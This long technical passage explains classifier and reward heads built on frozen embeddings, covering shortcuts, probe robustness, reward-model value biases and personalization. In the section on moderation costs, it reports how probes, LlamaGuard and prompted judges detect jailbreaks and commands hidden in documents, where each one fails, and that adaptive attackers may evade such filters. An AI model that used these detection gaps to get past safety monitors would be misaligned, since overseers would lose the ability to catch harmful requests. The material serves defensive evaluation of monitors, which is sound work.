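A short derivation shows what the head does with those labels. Split its weights into two parts, w = u + v, where u is some combination of the labeled posts' vectors and v is at right angles to all of them. Since v · xᵢ = 0 for every labeled post i, v has no effect on any labeled post's score and therefore none on the loss. But it does add ‖v‖² to the squared length of w and so raises the penalty. The best head therefore has v = 0, and its weights are a combination of the labeled vectors:

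w = Σ αᵢ xᵢ, so the score of a new post x is b + Σ αᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The head scores a new post by a weighted sum of its inner products with the posts the moderators labeled. In logistic regression, the weight on labeled post i is αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ)/λ, where yᵢ is the label, pᵢ is the predicted probability and λ is the regularization strength. Posts the moderators held back raise the scores of similar posts, posts they published lower them, and the posts the head fits worst have the largest weights. If the embeddings have length 1, the inner products are cosine similarities. The moderators' labels therefore affect a new post's score only through similarities determined by the provider's encoder.

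Ridge regression, which uses squared error as its loss, makes this easy to work out by hand. Take two labeled posts: A = (1, 0), held back and labeled +1, and B = (0, 1), published and labeled −1. With a penalty of 1 and no intercept, the head minimizes

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ + 1)² + w₁² + w₂²

The minimum is at w = (0.5, −0.5), which is half of A minus half of B. Suppose one encoder places a new post at (0.8, 0.6). Its score is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1, and the head holds it back. If another encoder places the same post at (0.6, 0.8), its score is −0.1 and the head publishes it, even though the moderators' labels are the same.

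The moderators can override the encoder's placement of the new post by labeling the post themselves. Suppose they would publish the post at (0.8, 0.6), and add it to the training set with the label −1. The weights become about (0.21, −0.72), and the post's score falls to −0.27. But the new label also changes the scores of other posts. The score of A falls from 0.5 to 0.21, and that of an unlabeled post at (0.9, 0.44) falls from +0.23 to −0.13. Whether the moderators would agree with this second change of sign depends on whether the two posts belong as close together as the encoder placed them.

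The encoder therefore has the most influence where labels are sparse. Even so, a head can work where similarity search fails. Posts about parking all resemble one another, but the positive and negative αs of the labeled parking posts can cancel most of what they share and leave the small difference that tracks respect.

Nonlinear heads can also change how distance between embeddings is measured. Beaglehole and colleagues replace the inner product with a similarity that decays with distance. After each round of fitting, their method finds the directions in which a small move changes the predictions most, and gives those directions more weight when measuring distance. On HaluEval, a test for false statements in generated answers, the method reached 93.8% accuracy, only slightly more than the 93.5% for logistic regression, when both combined all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

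An outside party can also skip the fitting and use labeled cases directly. *Case as Judge* (2026) uses a vote over 16 cases to decide whether content breaks a policy, with embeddings from the open encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Of the content it flagged as hateful, 88.0% was hateful, and it found 90.0% of the hateful content, compared with 80.6% and 84.8% for a fine-tuned model. The operator can change the policy without retraining, although one component needs training once at the start. Such a vote depends heavily on the encoder, because it has no way to correct misleading similarities between embeddings.

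### Shortcuts

A head may separate the training posts by something that only correlates with disrespect, such as topic, dialect or post length. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the real signal alone would give 100% accuracy.

A toy version with two numbers per post shows why. The first measures mockery, from negative (warm) to positive (mocking). The second is +1 if the post is about the disputed housing project and −1 if it isn't. The training set has four kinds of post:

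| Post | Vector | Verdict | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild mockery, housing | (1, 1) | Hold | 1 | 1 |
| Savage mockery, other topic | (3, −1) | Hold | 3 | 1 |
| Mildly polite, other topic | (−1, −1) | Publish | −1 | −1 |
| Very warm, housing | (−3, 1) | Publish | −3 | −1 |

Both sets of weights classify every training post correctly, with scores of at least 1 in absolute value. The first uses only mockery and has a squared length of 1. The second weights mockery and topic equally and has a squared length of 0.5. A head trained to find the smallest weights that meet this standard will use the second set. A mildly mocking post about parking, at (1, −1), and a mildly polite post about housing, at (−1, 1), will then both score 0, so the head can't distinguish them even though the embedding separates them perfectly.

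Kumar and colleagues' proof covers heads trained to maximize the margin between classes. Logistic regression approaches this solution when the classes are separable and training runs long enough without regularization. The proof requires the shortcut to hold only for the posts nearest the boundary. The researchers' test cases include tweet sentiment, where the prediction can track the author's race, and a synthetic task where it tracks sentence length.

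They also propose a way to measure how much the shortcut reduces accuracy. The forum would collect posts that break the pattern, meaning respectful posts about housing and disrespectful posts about anything else. It would then compare the head's accuracy on them with that of a "clean" head trained either only on housing posts or only on posts about other topics. If the ordinary head gets 60% right and the clean one 80%, the spuriousness score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that the shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy on these posts.

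### Control tasks

An older worry was that a probe might succeed by memorizing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn those tags only by memorizing which word has which. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

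A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe was so good at memorizing that its success on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, and because a task in which "love" is always a noun or always a verb doesn't resemble language. Researchers still use selectivity, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a high value as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That inference is too strong for the forum, because random labels have no connection with topic either. A head that relies entirely on the housing shortcut would do well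 on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so it would have a high selectivity.

A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will solve a task when a hidden state from its written reasoning is copied in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The experimenters shuffled the labels only among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

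The forum could shuffle its labels separately within the housing threads and within all the others. A head trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that housing threads contain more disrespect, but not what disrespect looks like. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.75 and the head trained on the real labels reaches 0.80, topic alone could account for most of the latter's success.

### New styles, languages and sources

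The strongest evidence on shortcuts comes from testing heads on data unlike their training data. Mishra and colleagues distinguished three kinds of change in the data. Their probes used activations from four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to classify medical answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers used a language model to rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang.

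Probes trained on the textbook versions lost about 0.10 of AUROC on average in the other styles. AUROC fell by only about 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training, but by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections, even though the subject was still medicine. Style did not explain the loss on the harder collection, which the researchers tested by rewriting its questions in the style of the original. The comparison slightly favors the style results, because the researchers chose the best layer for each style but kept the original layer for the new collections.

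In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar weakness in probes that detect malicious prompts. The study used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the AUROC was 0.912. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can do well by recognizing where a prompt came from. A separate probe identified the source dataset with 89.1% accuracy. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets containing both attacks and harmless text, so the one-sided datasets don't account for the whole gap. Seven standard remedies, including deleting the directions that identify the source, failed to close it.

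The failures are also more uneven than an average shows. The same probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in one unseen dataset and 42.8% in another. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on the same model's final layer reached an F1 (a score that combines misses and false alarms) of 99% on WildJailbreak, a collection of manipulative prompts. Fomin's probe, when trained without any WildJailbreak prompts, was 78.6% accurate on them. The two studies used different probes and measures, but much of the difference probably comes from whether the training data included prompts from the same source.

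The effect of changing language is harder to isolate. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on embeddings from seven open models to predict how well students had mastered a foreign language, using 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. Agreement with human ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from collections used in training and 0.379 on a collection left out of training. On the left-out collection, the probes scored just 0.043 higher than a baseline that used only the length of the essay, its sentences and its words.

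Those collections differ in essay topic and rating method as well as language. Some base a student's level on an exam and others on the course the student attended, so "intermediate" may mean different things in different collections. Inconsistent labels may therefore explain part of the failure. Results from the moderation system *LionGuard 2* support that explanation. Its training data contained almost no text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, but its designers applied one set of harm categories throughout. In a test written by native speakers, it beat five other safety models in Chinese and Malay, though it remained weak in Tamil.

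A head can fail on new data even when the embeddings still contain the information it needs. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best probes scored 0.63 on familiar data, where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal. It scored 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets, and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. The model's own probability for its answer, which requires no labels, scored 0.57 in every case. Probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still did well, so the information was present, but its relation to correctness had changed between datasets.

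Retraining the head on fresh labels fixes this. If many teenagers join the forum, labeling a few hundred of their posts may restore the head's performance without any change to the encoder.

A good score on familiar data is also a poor guide to choosing an encoder. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares 15 encoders of blood-cell images. The linear heads it tests all had average scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on images from the original source. But the encoders' ranking on those images correlated only weakly (0.13 to 0.38) with their ranking on images from the most different source.

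### Moderation in practice: accuracy and cost

*LionGuard 2* is the best test of whether an outside party can enforce its own standard, because Singapore's government technology agency built it on frozen OpenAI embeddings and uses it in government systems. On a Singlish benchmark, it reached an F1 of 88.1, compared with 64.0 for OpenAI's moderation service and 69.6 for Amazon's. The benchmark follows the agency's harm categories, which favors *LionGuard 2*, but the agency built it to enforce those categories.

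The head performed well mainly because of local training data. A head trained only on comments from Singaporean forums had an average F1 of 80.3, while the same head trained on public English datasets had 45.3. The final training set had 26,207 texts, labeled by language models from three companies. The designers chose these models by checking which of six candidates agreed best with six human annotators. The agency therefore relied on other companies' models to apply its standard to the training data, as well as on another company's encoder.

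The choice of encoder mattered about as much. When the designers trained the same head on five other encoders, the F1 on the Singlish benchmark fell to between 44.6 and 64.2. They warn that the encoders might rank differently in another domain.

In the pilot where the head roughly matched a much larger retrained model, the head trained in 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the larger one, the safety model LlamaGuard-3-8B, took 16 hours on a high-end graphics processor. LlamaGuard scored four points higher than the head on the Singlish benchmark (89.8 against 85.8) and no higher on the agency's own test set.

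Sentiment classification gives a rough idea of how much freezing the encoder reduces accuracy. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders reached 93.6% to 94.5% on SST-2, compared with 91.3% for the best frozen encoder in Moghadasi's study. Prompted language models ranged from 87.0% to 94.5%. A million classifications cost about $5 to $8 with the fine-tuned encoders and $192 to $600 with the language models. So an organization that can fine-tune an encoder already has a cheap classifier. The advantages of a frozen encoder are that the organization can retrain the classifier quickly and may be able to use an encoder whose weights the provider won't release.

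Heads on activations can cost even less to run, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes on Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Early versions failed when harmful material was in a very long input, because averaging over all the tokens diluted it. The researchers fixed much of this by using the score of the highest-scoring stretch of text instead. Google has since deployed such probes, but as the model's provider it had access that an ordinary customer lacks.

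The comparison depends on the type of content. The table shows the share of each type that three methods caught in Fomin's tests, where the probe was not trained on the dataset used for testing.

| Content | LlamaGuard | Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge | Probe, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
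| Commands hidden in documents or emails | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

LlamaGuard performs far better on open requests, the kind its makers trained it for, while the probe performs much better on hidden commands. The judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. Across four versions of the prompt, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden commands, and the version that caught 93% wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

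A head can classify the cases it scores very low or very high and pass the rest to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either model alone, though the margins of error were wide. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* cites a 2024 comparison in which the best language models scored about 8 F1 points higher than an embedding classifier but took about 56 times as long. Sending only the uncertain cases to the language model came within about 2% of its accuracy in half the time. Language models have improved since these tests, so their lead in accuracy may now be larger. The forum could send its uncertain cases to moderators instead of a language model.

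### Decoding an attribute and using it

When a probe reads an attribute from a model's activations, it shows that the attribute is available there, but not that the model relies on it. Kumar and colleagues point out that a representation can contain a feature that the classifier reading it doesn't use. For example, a bank might find that a probe can recover applicants' dialect from the embeddings of their letters, but the probe's accuracy would be the same whether or not the bank's credit head gave dialect any weight.

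Showing that a model uses an attribute requires changing that attribute, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. For activations, that means editing them while the model runs. Even then, a null result can mislead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information. One reason to agree is that if a model stores an attribute in two places, deleting one copy may change nothing. Similarly, when Fomin switched off 14 features that acted as shortcuts, the AUROC hardly moved because other features took their place.

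For a forum that just wants to sort posts, the attributes that matter are the ones its own head uses, and the forum can identify them without access to the encoder. It doesn't matter whether the encoder's maker intended respect to be readable, or whether any other model uses it.

### Audit data an outside party can collect

The most direct evidence comes from pairs of posts that differ in only one respect. The forum can rewrite a post in another dialect, move the same insult from a housing thread to a parking thread, or pad a post to twice its length, and then compare the scores. For a linear head, the change in z is exactly w · (x′ − x), where x and x′ are the embeddings of the two versions. Someone has to check that each rewrite still deserves the original verdict, particularly if a language model wrote it. All versions of a post must also stay together in either the training or the test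 data, as Mishra and colleagues arranged, or the head may recognize content from training.

The number of pairs limits what the forum can conclude. If the verdict changes in none of 60 pairs, the true rate of changes could still be about 5%.

A moderator can also test the head with pairs of posts that should get opposite verdicts, by turning a mocking post into a respectful one with as few edits as possible and keeping its topic and length the same. If the score barely changes, the head is probably relying on something other than tone. The moderator can later add these pairs to the training set, which makes the head rely less on topic because topic no longer predicts the label.

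The forum can run other checks on ordinary posts if it records each post's thread, date and author. It can hold out one thread at a time, as Fomin held out one dataset at a time, or train on older posts and test on newer ones. It can also train a simple baseline on only post length and topic. If the baseline does nearly as well as the head, the embeddings add little beyond length and topic.

The forum knows every α and every vector in the derived formula, so it can also check any decision by listing the labeled posts that contributed most to it. For example, the head might have held back a respectful post about parking because of a dozen angry posts about housing. A moderator can see at once that the comparison is wrong, even though nobody outside the provider can say why the encoder placed those posts close together.

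These checks cover only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to test, and they don't simulate members who are trying to get past the filter. Fomin warns that a head that transfers well to unseen datasets may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. To test for that, the forum would have to ask people to try to evade the filter and keep the posts that succeed.

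## Reward models and the values of the base model

A head trained on yes-or-no verdicts learns what the forum's moderators accept, but not which of two acceptable replies they prefer. The forum would need those preferences if it wanted a chatbot to draft replies in its name. A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs and gives each output a score. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, called the base model, by replacing the layer that predicts words with a head that produces a single number. The scores can still reflect some of the base model's biases.

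### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set it out, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two replies to the same message determine the probability that people prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the moderators choose the higher-scoring option. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss used for classifiers, with the moderators' choice as the label. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A score of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores.

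If the head is linear, with r = w · x + b, the constant b cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = w · (x_A − x_B)

Training the head is then logistic regression on the differences between embeddings. This gives comparisons an advantage over single verdicts, because subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of what the replies share. If both discuss the same parking rule, much of the topic is removed, and more of the difference in tone remains. Differences in length also remain, so the head can still learn to score longer replies higher.

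### How a score shapes behavior

The forum can use the scores without changing the chatbot by posting the highest-scoring of several drafts, a method called best-of-N sampling. If one draft in five is respectful, a batch of ten will contain at least one 89% of the time.

With an open model, the forum can also train on the scores. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The ideal result of this training is

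new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β · reward)

where β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. Suppose a chatbot answers a complaint with a sneering reply 80% of the time and a gracious one 20% of the time. If the gracious reply scores 2 points higher and β is 1, its probability rises to 65%. Had it started at 0.1%, it would rise only to 0.7%. The result depends on the leanings of both the model that writes and the model that scores.

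A reward model that is good at choosing replies may be poor for training. Malik and colleagues trained one open model, Tulu 3 8B, against 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. Nine reward models built on Tulu itself, and trained on suitable prompts, raised the average to about 60. Three others, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had higher benchmark scores and did better at best-of-N selection, but training against them gave averages of only 54.5 to 56.4. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model, so sharing a pretrained model was not enough to make a good match. An outside party whose reward model and chatbot come from different providers may therefore do better to select drafts with the reward model than to train on its scores.

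### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that values carry over from the base model. It uses exhaustive token search, in which a reward model is given a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both reward models on the same preference data.

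To measure the difference, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists had sorted by the values they express. One list covers the "Big Two": agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The researchers put 54 versions of the question to each of ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computing time, the researchers scored only the listed words in this part of the study.

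When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply favored certain words would rank them high for both questions. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random result from the family that ranked a category higher would place it above a random result from the other family about 61% of the time.

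In both families, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words on average. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second word list, based on Moral Foundations Theory, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever family ranked the words higher for the best thing also ranked them higher for the worst thing. This may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly rather than a judgment of their worth.

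### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The pattern appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original pretrained versions.

The formula for reinforcement learning offers another way to compare two models. Running it backwards gives the reward that would turn one model into the other, which is proportional to log q − log p, where p and q are the probabilities the two models give a token. Rare tokens distort this measure. If p is one in a billion and q is one in 100,000, the log ratio is 9.2, although neither model would ever produce the token in practice. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

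score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The rare token now scores about 0.00005, while a token with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5 scores 0.32. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and those ten words received the highest scores.

Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest going from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size. These model families date from 2024 and newer ones may differ, so an outside party would need to test the base model it plans to use.

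### Identical data, different bases

The ten reward models differed in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They trained one pair on the Skywork collection of about 77,000 comparisons, and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

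With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant. Training on the preference data made the models' scores more similar. The Gemma-based model began to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model began to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

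The amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. That much data was not enough for a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, which favored communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap did not narrow at all with the Skywork data, and it still differed from Llama after 106,000 comparisons.

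The forum may not need 100,000 comparisons to enforce its own standard. The two collections are general-purpose, so few of their comparisons are likely to bear on whether freedom is better than love. Where the labels don't settle a question, the base model has more influence. A few hundred comparisons on the disputed question might have far more effect, but the study did not test this. It also relied mainly on one-word answers, and the training curves come from a single question. The group's earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several words found similar patterns, which is some evidence that the result extends to longer text.

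### Would a frozen base pass on more?

None of this is direct evidence about frozen embeddings. The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's existing weights and so changes its activations. A reward model's formula doesn't show whether the embeddings were frozen. *CRISP* (2026), which develops reward models for cultural propriety, uses the same formula as a frozen linear head but trains every weight in the model along with the head.

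A frozen base model will probably pass on more of its leanings than one trained with LoRA. In the LoRA runs, the preference data could narrow the gap between Gemma and Llama by changing both the activations and the head, whereas a head on frozen embeddings can only reweight those embeddings. The gap was still present early in training even though a standard reward model discards the base model's word-predicting layer, so it probably reached the scores through the activations, which a head on frozen embeddings would also use.

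Christian and colleagues also examined reward models trained by another group. The training method keeps the base model's word-predicting layer and preserves its ability to generate text. These models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. The method may be the cause, since it keeps the activations closer to their original state, but other differences in training could also explain the result.

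A new head, however, favors neither love nor freedom until it is trained. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the language model and updates only the head, partly because earlier studies found that retraining just the last layer on a small dataset can make a model more robust. How reliable the scores are then depends heavily on the head's weights, which come entirely from the preference data.

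Both arguments can be right. As with a classifier head, new labels can correct the scores of the replies they cover, but their effect on other replies depends on the provider's embeddings. Freezing the base should therefore matter little for questions the labels cover well and more for questions they don't.

### Reward heads on stored embeddings

The closest experiment is by Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*. They generated ten replies to each of thousands of prompts from a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset. They stored each reply's embedding from Gemma-2B, a list of 2,048 numbers, and trained small neural networks and decision trees on 500 to 10,000 comparisons. For contrast, they trained reward models from whole language models, including Gemma-2B with LoRA.

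On harmlessness, the heads matched the reward models built from whole language models. On helpfulness, they fell behind the one built from Gemma-2B, which improved more as labels became more accurate and more numerous. When comparisons were few or often wrong, with error rates up to about 45%, the heads did as well or better. Averaging the scores of ten heads improved results, though the benefit shrank as the labels became more accurate. The heads also trained much faster, taking 8 to 28 seconds for 10,000 examples on a CPU, compared with 79 minutes on a GPU for the Gemma-2B reward model.

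This result shows that a frozen base model can support a useful reward model, but it doesn't show whose values the reward model ends up with. All the heads used Gemma-2B embeddings, so there was no second base model to compare. The preference comparisons came from another reward model, used in place of human judges, and that model may have inherited leanings of its own.

A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could embed the same comparisons with Gemma and Llama, train a head on each set of embeddings, and score the agency and communion words with both heads. The forum could similarly train heads on two providers' embeddings and look for replies that the heads rank differently. Those replies are the most worth sending to the moderators, because the existing labels don't determine how to rank them.

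A frozen base model does not always give good results. *OR Else* (2026), which studies a training method for language models, put a head with about a million trainable parameters on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B and trained it on 8,000 comparisons. The head ranked only 60% to 61% of those same comparisons correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The experimenters then used it to train other models. A chatbot trained on the head's scores would follow a very rough version of the original judgments.

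Even a head with good benchmark accuracy may not pick the best drafts. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) obtained strong results from a linear head on frozen representations of images and text. Retraining the head on verified outputs of the model it was meant to judge made it better at selecting captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. This suggests collecting comparisons between drafts from the forum's own chatbot, since those contain the mistakes the head will have to detect.

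### A preference for related models' text

Malik and colleagues found that reward models also favor text written by their own base model. They collected eight language models' replies to 977 prompts and ranked them with reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Each group of reward models ranked the replies of its own base model, or of a close relative, higher than the other groups did. Differences in quality can't explain this, because all the groups ranked the same replies.

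The lean was slight but statistically significant, and it held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The data also had an effect, since models trained on Tulu's preference data favored Tulu's replies more. The researchers trained whole models, so the size of the effect could differ for a head trained on frozen embeddings.

The base models' abilities also carried over to the reward models. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B judged mathematical answers better than some based on models ten times as large, in line with Qwen's strength in mathematics.

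If the forum uses a reward model to choose between drafts from several chatbots, it may unintentionally favor the chatbot related to the reward model's base model. The forum can check for this by having moderators rank the drafts without knowing which chatbot wrote them, then seeing whether the reward model consistently ranks any chatbot's drafts higher than the moderators do.

### Personal heads on a shared representation

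So far the forum has had a single standard. It might instead want a separate score for each member or group, but few people will make thousands of comparisons. A common solution is to learn a short shared representation φ from everyone's choices and give each user i a personal set of weights λᵢ:

score for user i = λᵢ · φ(reply)

Suppose φ has two numbers, for directness and warmth, which a member weights by λ₁ and λ₂. The member prefers a reply at (0.9, 0.2) to one at (0.4, 0.8), so 0.5λ₁ must be greater than 0.6λ₂. They then prefer a reply at (0.5, 0.8) to one at (0.7, 0.1), so 0.7λ₂ must be greater than 0.2λ₁. If the choices contain no errors, the member weights directness between 1.2 and 3.5 times as heavily as warmth. Two judgments would barely constrain 3,072 separate weights. But if φ has no number that tracks mockery, no choice of personal weights can penalize it.

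*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyzes when this approach learns efficiently. The theory assumes a fixed embedding, a shared representation φ learned on top of it, and a linear head fitted for each user. Its central condition is user diversity, meaning that the users' weights must together span every direction in φ that could change which reply is best. If every existing user ignores warmth, for example, their choices provide no information about which replies are warm, so a new user who cares about warmth would gain little from the shared representation.

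Kang measures performance by regret, the reward lost by recommending something other than a user's best reply. With diversity, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Kang proves that without diversity, regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. This minimum grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand rounds and a million.

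The proofs assume that users' rewards have this form and that each user's best reply beats the next best by a minimum margin. Together with Kang's other technical assumptions, this seems to rule out the failure case for existing users. If no user's choices could distinguish two versions of φ, both would give every user the same scores and therefore the same best reply. Kang's result for data collected in advance does not separately assume diversity. The diversity condition is probably more useful as advice about whom to recruit, particularly if the forum expects new members with different priorities. The supporting evidence is simulated. In the online test, ten artificial users with diverse weights made choices over 400,000 rounds, and regret leveled off as predicted.

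### How well personalization works so far

Results with real people are weaker. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested three personalized methods on users who had typically made only 5 to 15 comparisons. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the methods based on Llama-3.1-8B predicted 55% to 57% of choices, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's choices predicted 68%. The comparison is uneven because the Bradley–Terry model had much more training data, but an outside party would also have to choose between pooling its data and dividing it by user.

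Ryan and colleagues had more success when a language model wrote a description of each user from their past choices, then used the description and examples to judge new replies. With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison, and five comparisons were enough to beat the same model without personal information.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question has two replies, one that meets the user's criteria and one designed to avoid them. Human raters rated both kinds of reply highly for general quality, though they rated those that met the criteria somewhat higher. The table shows how often several methods picked the right reply. Two personalized methods, VPL and PAL, train small networks on frozen Llama-3.1-8B embeddings in this test. VPL learns a compact representation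 of each user, and PAL mixes a few typical sets of preferences.

| Method | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, without user information | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| VPL, with user profile | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| PAL, with user profile | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Classifier using only words such as "the" and "of" | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, with the user's criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

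The best score without the criteria, 75.9%, came from a model that had no information about the user. It could do well only where personal criteria overlap with common ideas of a good answer. When given the criteria, the same model was almost always right, so the hard part is working out what each person wants.

The frozen heads performed poorly. PAL was close to chance, and VPL did worse in arts than a classifier that ignored content. That classifier trained on examples from the benchmark, while VPL and PAL trained on Chatbot Arena data, so distribution shift may explain part of their weakness. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it can't measure how a personal head improves as its user makes more comparisons.

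## Removing unwanted information from embeddings

Embeddings from general-purpose encoders often contain clues to a writer's sex, race or dialect, which an outside party may want its system to ignore. If the forum's moderators have held back more posts in one dialect than in others, a head can fit their labels partly by penalizing that dialect, a shortcut like the one that penalized posts about housing.

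Concept erasure aims to change embeddings so that no later head can predict a chosen attribute from them. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) give the example of an employer whose CV-screening software shouldn't respond to signs of gender. The approach suits outside parties because they can apply it to vectors the encoder has already produced, and one treatment covers every head they train afterwards. It requires examples labeled with the attribute, so to make its filter ignore dialect, the forum must first record which dialect some of its members write in.

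### From one direction to LEACE

Early methods found a single direction associated with an attribute, such as the line from "he" to "she" in word embeddings, and subtracted it. In "Lipstick on a Pig" (2019), Gonen and Goldberg argued that this covered up gender bias in those embeddings without removing it.

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes an attribute from embeddings over repeated rounds. In each round, the user trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, then deletes the direction of the probe's weights from every embedding. The rounds continue until a new probe can no longer predict the attribute. Each deletion also removes any useful information along that direction.

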